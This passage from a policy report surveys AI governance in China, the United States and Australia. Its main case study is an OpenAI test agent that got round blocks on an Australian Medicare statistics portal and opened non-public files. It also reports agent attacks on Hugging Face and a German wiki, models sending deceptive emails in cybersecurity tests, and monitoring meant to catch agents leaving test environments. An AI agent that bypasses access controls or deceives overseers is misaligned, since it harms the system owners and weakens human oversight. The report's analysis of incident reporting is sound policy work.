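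China made its international proposals in Shanghai, at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference. On 26 July 2025, the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan of 13 points, ranging from computing infrastructure to energy use and training for developing countries. The point on safety comes closest to a mature framework. It calls for a system of risk testing and for countries to share information about threats and respond jointly to emergencies, but it sets no deadlines and does not say who should carry out the work. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports that the July 2026 conference produced two more plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics. According to Brookings, the first covers eight areas, including computing and security governance.

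On the day it published the 2025 plan, China proposed a permanent body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A foreign ministry official said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and any government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed at the end of July, according to Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) and the Chinese press.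 By November the total was 38, at least 28 of them African or Asian.

The agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, quotes its commitments to the purposes of the UN Charter, "extensive consultation" and a "people-centered approach". The aims are to advance cooperation on AI, keep it safe, fair and beneficial, and widen access to it. They do not include common tests, inspections or a duty to report accidents. The announcements also leave open how members will vote and who will pay. These questions matter a great deal because China, the host, is by far the strongest AI power in the organisation.

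On 6 November, the Standing Committee of China's parliament approved the agreement, making China the first of the 38 to ratify it (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). The Russian government has also accepted it and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the news agency Tatar-inform. As of December 2026, preparations for WAICO were under way, but it had not started work.

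### Help for countries without a voice

China's case is that most countries have little say in the existing arrangements. Seven rich democracies wrote the G7's code of conduct. Kenya is the only African member of the network that compares testing methods, while WAICO has at least 13 African founders. Brookings reports that in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. China is offering those governments help with capacity-building. In July, Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

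Chinese officials deny that the organisation competes with the UN. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports that they called it a "useful supplement" when they proposed it. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman repeated in September 2026 that the UN should play the main role. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, writing in a journal of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), recommends starting with limited cooperation that can later drive larger mechanisms. Kerry and colleagues defend the network of Western-led bodies in roughly the same way.

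### A rival system around Chinese standards

Other observers see WAICO as a bid to control the rules. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) says that WAICO sits outside the UN system and reflects Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. Brookings describes an "alternative institutional structure". Framework 3.0 supports this reading, because TC260 names WAICO as a platform for aligning countries' governance rules and technical standards. If WAICO's first guidelines resemble TC260's, a country that adopts them would find it easier to buy Chinese systems than other systems. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expected in 2025 that the CAC would keep its own rules at home while the new body represented China and its allies abroad.

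Much of the evidence suggests that China is building something looser than a bloc. It still works through ISO and IEC, where it led the drafting of a standard on data quality. WAICO members have not promised to adopt Chinese rules. Kazakhstan, a founding member, also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, in June 2026, according to Brookings. A government that can get training from China and chips from the United States has little reason to choose between them.

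The guidelines will matter more than the speeches have. If WAICO passes its drafts to ISO, or accepts certificates based on other countries' tests, it will add capacity that the present arrangements lack. If it recognises only its own certificates, a company in Jakarta that sells AI to both China and Europe will have to meet two sets of requirements. Neither outcome would give Indonesia a right to be told about an accident in a Chinese laboratory. The 2025 action plan mentions sharing such information, but WAICO's reported aims do not.

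## The United States: frontier developers under state laws and voluntary pledges

Most of the companies that build frontier AI are American, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of their models. An American developer can release a model without anyone's permission, whereas a Chinese start-up waits for the authorities to test its chatbot before launch. A few states require documents and incident reports from developers, who can also volunteer for a federal review.

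### What the White House wants from Congress

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress preempt, or override, state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with one light national standard. States could not regulate the development of AI at all, because the administration considers it a matter of interstate commerce, foreign policy and national security. They would keep their general laws against fraud and for the protection of children and consumers, their zoning powers over data centres and their rules on how their own agencies use AI. Congress would create no new federal body to regulate AI.

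The recommendations contain little about the risks of frontier models. The main one on this subject is that national security agencies should have the technical skill to understand what these models can do and should plan for any concerns, in consultation with developers. If Congress enacted the text as written, states would lose their power over developers, and the law would not replace it with a federal duty to test models or report accidents.

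In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and cutting off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the laws stand unless a court or Congress overturns them.

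### A federal review with unpublished rules

The federal government examines some models before release if the developer agrees. The White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, required officials to develop a classified way of measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences or clearance for new models.

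In early August, the large developers agreed to a voluntary procedure under which a developer can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The government did not publish the text. According to people familiar with it, the procedure covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but defines neither condition. Models whose weights anyone can download appear to fall outside it, including the DeepSeek and Alibaba models that worry officials in Washington most.

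During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and even the developer's staff would have limited access. Such care is warranted. In July, during cybersecurity tests at Britain's AI Security Institute, two American models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards.

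Secrecy also has a technical justification, the same one METR has for withholding most of its tasks. But China publishes the pass marks for its compulsory test, while the American test is both optional and classified, so a foreign regulator cannot learn what an American model had to do to pass or compare the result with its own. Because outsiders cannot read the rulebook, critics can raise opposite objections to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, objects that a rulebook known only to companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

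### The accord of 29 September

Nearly two dozen technology executives met Trump at the White House on 29 September. Six of them, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

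Each company is to have four layers of control:

1. Staff monitor what models can do during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
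4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text leaves open turning the steps into law later. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, sees a real change in Trump's position, since he had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax" and his officials had distrusted the groups best placed to do the audits.

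Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards. Until they do, each company decides what "as intended" means. Suppose one developer wants its monitoring to catch 90% of an AI agent's attempts to leave a test environment, and an auditor finds that it catches 91%. A second developer aims for 99% and catches 97%. The first would pass its audit and the second would fail, although the first misses three times the share of attempts.

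Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thinks the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard wants legal liability and regulation, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions. The main issue in the dispute is what happens when an auditor finds a serious fault and the board does nothing. Under the accord, the company faces no penalty and does not have to tell the government or the public.

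### Duties under state law

State legislators have been much more active than Congress. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most concern particular uses or harms. California and New York have also passed laws regulating developers of frontier models, and Illinois has restricted how employers use AI.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
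|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | RAISE Act | Amendment to the Human Rights Act (HB 3773) |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| Who must act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above the same two thresholds | Employers with at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks of the year |
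| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework; register with a new state office | Do not use AI that has a discriminatory effect; tell workers and applicants when AI is used |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | None |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | Remedies under existing discrimination law |

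California's threshold is the same as South Korea's, so its law also doesn't cover the chatbot model in the earlier example, which falls under the EU's rules but not South Korea's. For the smallest company subject to all of the California law's duties, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3%.

California requires large developers to write their own safety frameworks, as companies promised to do in Seoul. Each developer must explain how it judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer chooses its own thresholds and tests. Unlike the Seoul pledges, which were voluntary, these frameworks are enforceable, because the state's attorney general can seek a fine if a developer doesn't follow its own framework.

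This also gives a company a reason to promise less. A developer may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The definition of an incident is narrow. A break-in by a model that escaped its developer's control counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, the developer must report it only in limited circumstances. For example, it must do so if the model, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, deceived the developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests. A company's lawyers could argue that it has no duty to report such a case.

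In Illinois, by contrast, an employer who ranks applicants with the hiring program described earlier is responsible for its effect, whatever the seller intended. The same employer appears to have no duties in South Korea. But the Illinois law does not specify how to measure discrimination, so the program, which passed one fairness test and failed another, could be lawful or unlawful depending on how a court reads the word "effect".

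### Bills in Congress since October

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that they will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats from January. A majority can pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If everyone voted, Democrats would need 31 more House votes and 11 more Senate votes to override a veto, so a law on frontier AI almost certainly needs Republican support or Trump's signature.

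The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. They released a draft in June that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and introduced the bill in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would have to undergo independent audits and report incidents. The commerce secretary could also order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No American official has that power now. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators have also considered a power to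 block unsafe models, along with a legal duty of care for AI companies and an override of state laws.

On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the override from a ceiling to a floor, so that state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. If Congress set a seven-day deadline for incident reports, a ceiling would replace both state deadlines, giving developers four more days to report to New York. A floor would keep New York's 72-hour deadline and shorten California's from 15 days to seven.

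*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, argued for one standard that a company can follow in all 50 states. When states set different minimum requirements, a developer can usually comply with all of them by meeting the strictest. But Schruers pointed to online safety laws that require a company to verify users' ages and also restrict the personal data it could use to do so. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states.

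Other members of Congress want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no consensus in early December on preemption or on which ideas would make it into a final law. The AI measure with the best chance of passing before January would limit chip sales to China, and House leaders of both parties support adding it to the annual defence bill.

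### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may be no safer. The new policy instead commits the company to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

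The argument has merit, because a cautious company can lose out in the same way as the cautious country in the earlier game. But if several developers adopt the same condition, it can keep all of them from pausing. Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B, and either would need six months to build proper safeguards. A does not pause because B would overtake it, and B does not pause because it has no lead. A could stop, finish the work and still be in front only if its lead were longer than six months. A pledge of this kind is therefore weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to hurry.

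The company also judges its own lead, and it has an interest in finding that lead too short. Even an honest estimate could be wrong in either direction, because a rival's best model may be unreleased.

Anthropic gave up its advance promise to pause, which other companies and governments could have relied on when planning their own commitments. A company will still sometimes delay a model voluntarily, as Meta did that year over safety and security concerns. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, therefore overstated the change when it titled its report "The end of voluntary pauses".

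### The argument about China

Washington uses the same reasoning about China that companies use about their rivals. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) summarises the president's long-standing view that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China lead. The March recommendations apply this argument to the states, saying they must not act contrary to a national strategy of "global AI dominance".

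Supporters can point to how close the race with China has become. Nolan describes Chinese open-weight models as "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier. If American rules delayed developers by a few months and that were enough for China to take the lead, the United States would lose its influence over how the most capable systems work, and Chinese developers would not be bound by the rules. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the total depends on the group's own assumptions about productivity.

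The argument that state laws endanger the American lead over China is weaker than its supporters claim. Writing a safety framework and reporting an accident within 15 days takes a few people some weeks, which is hardly enough to lose a national lead. A compulsory pause could do more damage, but neither California nor New York requires one. China also makes its own developers pass tests before launch, though these deal mostly with content. The UN's scientific panel measured an American lead in computing power, which suggests that the United States has a larger margin than close model scores show.

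American chip policy also fits poorly with the argument that a few months could decide the AI race. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia, the largest seller, has since halted deliveries of the approved chip. A government that believed the argument would have had more reason to refuse those licences than to oppose incident reports. Supporters of the sales reply that China makes chips too and would make more if it could not buy them, as Trump said in November.

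The fear is better founded for a pause than for disclosure, and the remedy for it is an agreement to stop together.

### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter calling for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did.

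The replies, which the news agency ANI collected, offered more support than commitment. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the offer on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay as evidence that companies could manage by themselves.

A company can take only the first step on its own. Evaluators working inside the company could see training runs, internal use and incidents that outside testers never hear about, which would help with the verification that every international instrument lacks. Their value depends on what they may publish and whether the company can dismiss them. The second step is harder commercially, and also legally, because competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking American antitrust law unless the government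 gives them legal protection. The third step requires a president who supports it.

Trump has refused to slow development. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, though he also calls for care. The accord he signed two and a half weeks after Amodei's essay includes outside auditors and meetings on standards but does not address the pace of development. At the signing, Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

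Pressure from elsewhere has grown. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI, which is in some tension with his employer's September position. A new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign for a halt to all frontier development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws, though Congress would have to pass a law to impose the pause.

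### The incident channel with China

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed at a summit in Washington in late September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The two governments describe nearly the same agreement. China's foreign ministry announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese name for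 the dialogue uses "AI".

The difference in names is harmless unless the two sides begin using them for different systems. The lack of a definition of an incident is more serious. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the definition would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gave the best reason for having a channel: if one country's AI agents accidentally got into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how its government could convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

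Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no such agreement in any written statement. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that they would have "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these would contain or when negotiators would write them.

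Two months of talks have therefore produced more spoken agreement than written agreement. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to talk, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A working communication channel would be a smaller achievement than a treaty, but still useful, since it would not require either side to slow down or admit inspectors.

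The American end of the channel also has a gap that diplomats cannot close. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's computers and nobody was hurt, the developer might decide that California's law did not require a report. If it did report, it would have 15 days to do so, and the report would go to the state's emergency office, which may pass it to Washington but does not have to. An American official could then call Beijing knowing less about the incident than the Chinese engineers who found it.

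## Australia: a foreign developer's AI agent in a government system

In June 2026 an American company's AI agent got into Australian government computers. Nobody was hurt. The government of Australia, a close ally of the United States, first heard of the breach 84 days later, in an email to a public inbox. Australians use AI widely, but mostly through models that foreign companies build, so their officials depended on the developer for much of what they learned about the breach.

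### From the breach to the hearing

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test of its abilities. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a federal health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got round the blocks and opened non-public files.

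The portal holds aggregate figures for researchers. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or passwords, deleted data or kept a way to regain access. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was more guarded, saying in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

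| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Canberra) | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing past tests | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff open the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 89 |
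| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 93 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 98 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers to a parliamentary committee in Sydney | 110 |
| 10 November | The government accepts a review's 18 recommendations | 145 |

OpenAI took 54 days to learn of the breach and another 30 to tell Australia. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a report on the aggregator HeadTopics, adds that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. By then the company's security team had known about the breach for about three weeks.

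The Australian government lost time too. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI wrote to an address that researchers normally use to report weaknesses in the agency's software. The email arrived at 2.42 am, and nobody read it until a routine check of the inbox the next afternoon. The email took another eight days to reach the officials who coordinate the national response. According to the tabled messages, government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready to.

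Altman declined to appear at the hearing and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The hearing also revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken data, some of it non-public, from at least five federal and state websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

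### Whether any rule required a warning

Before the breach, the nearest thing to an international rule was the OECD's common reporting format, published in February 2025. It has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it, including what happened, how severe the harm was and which AI system caused it. Countries that used the format could compare cases, but its use is voluntary and it sets no deadline. The OECD also defines an incident by its harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. A break-in to a statistics portal might therefore count only as a hazard, an event that could plausibly have led to such harm.

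The strictest reporting duty that might apply is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay". Fortune (2026) gives the time limits as 15 days and, for the most severe cases, two. The day counts for these models come from the code of practice, which OpenAI signed and which also allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is debatable whether the duty covers a model that OpenAI had not released, or a minor breach outside the EU. If it did, a five-day limit would have run out on 16 August. But the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, which has no duty to pass it to the Australian government.

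California's law, which requires most reports only when there is death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, did not apply to this case. If it had, OpenAI would have had until 26 August to tell the state's emergency office, again with no duty to tell Australia.

In Australia, the duty to report a cyber incident falls on the victim. Operators of critical infrastructure must tell the Australian Signals Directorate about an incident within 12 hours if its impact is significant and within 72 hours otherwise. Government agencies report to the directorate under a separate security policy. Under privacy law, an organisation that loses control of personal information must tell the regulator and the people affected if serious harm is likely, and it has 30 days to assess a suspected breach. The rules are based on the assumption that the organisation will notice the intrusion or hear of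 it from someone, and that the intruder is a criminal who would not report it.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Did it require OpenAI to tell Australia? | Last date for a report, had it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD format | Anyone who chooses to use it | No | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer to the AI Office | No | 16 August for a serious cyber breach, to Brussels |
| California's frontier law | Developer to the state's emergency office | No | 26 August, to California |
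| Australian cyber rules | Operator or agency to the signals directorate | No | None for OpenAI |
| Australian privacy law | Holder of the data to the regulator and the people affected | No | None for OpenAI |

OpenAI therefore does not seem to have broken any reporting rule that protected Australia. The Czech report *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, published by Computertrends, correctly states that disclosure is currently up to the companies.

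### Hugging Face and the German wiki

The intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, became public much sooner because the victim noticed it. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had established who was behind it. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

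OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of past agent activity that it began after the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Without that attack on a better-defended victim, the 54 days might have been much longer. When OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, it had known about the Medicare breach for 15 days, and the Australian public did not hear about it for another month.

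Fortune reported on 7 September, three days before the email to Services Australia, that Representative Pat Ryan said he and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer. Also on 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about a German wiki that the company's agents had hijacked, but would not say when the report had arrived. The EU therefore had a report about a wiki before Australia had one about a government portal. Two cases are weak evidence that a legal duty made the difference, but they fit Kwon's account. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that the company had been trying to invent a standard for "our voluntary actions".

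OpenAI can evidently move faster. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off when they use the internet in ways they should not. He said this had allowed OpenAI to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic told the hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site. Nobody outside the two companies can check either statement against their logs.

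### What the Australian government decided

In July 2026, Andrew Charlton, a minister responsible for AI policy, ruled out a single AI safety regulator. The breach had happened weeks earlier, but no one in Canberra knew of it yet. Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, quotes him as saying that the government would work through "every relevant agency and regulator" and existing laws. The Australian AI Safety Institute would advise those regulators, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

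On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a rapid review. The department's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting thresholds and channels, the duties of AI companies, and whether existing offences deter such incidents. The government published the review's recommendations on 10 November but not the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the reviewers concluded about the portal's defences, or why Services Australia missed the intrusion.

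The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, but ministers announced that they would legislate. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists the planned duties. Frontier developers that want to operate in Australia would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, accept independent evaluation, quickly notify the government of incidents and adapt to new standards. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties".

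The announcement does not specify which models are covered, when the duties start or how many hours "rapidly" means. The government planned to issue national AI standards by the end of 2026, with a proper method of notification, and to introduce legislation in 2027. Albanese told reporters that Australia was a "first mover", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Australia was the first to announce a reporting duty in response to a foreign agent's break-in, but the EU, South Korea and California already had reporting duties.

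### What a country can do from outside

Services Australia could examine its own server and, with help from the signals directorate, find out which files the agent had accessed and close the weakness. OpenAI held the agent's instructions, its record of each step and the model itself, so only the company could say why the agent had persisted or where else it had gone. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Australian officials had no power to demand either.

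The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, although the victim was a government agency. A case would have been difficult anyway, because computer offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and Kwon said that the breach was an accident. Police can ask the United States for evidence under a legal assistance treaty, but only for a criminal investigation.

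The government is considering an offence of failing to prevent such acts. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wants to rule out the defence that someone "did not know the computer was loaded". Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe on its behalf, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. If the same rule applied to the Medicare case, prosecutors would have to prove that the agent entered the portal without permission, and OpenAI would have to prove that its precautions were adequate. This would give the company a strong reason to keep and produce its logs.

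Australia has the most power over foreign AI developers that sell to Australians. It can fine and question them and, as South Korea does, require them to appoint a local representative. The planned law relies on this power by applying to frontier companies that operate in the country. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was not on sale in Australia, so the law would cover OpenAI only because it also sells ChatGPT there. A foreign developer with no Australian customers could do the same damage and have no obligations under the law.

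A country's size also affects how much political pressure it can apply. Albanese could telephone Altman, and an apology followed, but a poorer country might not get its call returned. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* notes that the Australian government also wants to attract investment from American AI companies, which limits how hard it will push.

The remaining measures are defensive. The minister for government services asked her agency to move the portal's data from its ageing system to a better-protected platform. *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, published by the national cyber agency, ASD's ACSC, advises organisations on the danger. These measures also help against criminals' agents, which no reporting duty will reach.

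### What a cross-border duty would need

A duty to warn other countries would have to cover models in testing, because OpenAI's agent was being tested at the time. It would also need a trigger that does not depend on harm. Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and that is a usable trigger. A developer would report whenever its agent gets past a block on someone else's system, even if nothing valuable was behind it. It would not have to report ordinary visits to public pages, such as the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites, which Marles described as "entirely normal".

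The time limit should start when the developer has good reason to suspect a breach, with a short first notice and a fuller report later. South Korea's rule for its most capable models already sets deadlines in stages, the first at 24 hours. If such a rule had covered this case, Australia would have heard on 12 August. Kwon concluded that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". An early notice may be wrong or may expose a weakness before anyone has repaired it, so the first notice should be confidential.

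A reporting deadline would not have helped during the 54 days when OpenAI did not know about the incident. The duty to report also has to require developers to monitor their agents while they run and keep the logs, because a developer that does not monitor its agents has nothing to report.

Penalties need some arithmetic. Suppose that admitting a breach costs a company *C* in lost trust and contracts, that outsiders would discover a hidden breach with probability *q*, and that the fine for hiding it is *P*. A company that hides the breach can expect to pay q(C + P), so reporting is cheaper only if

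P > C(1 − q)/q

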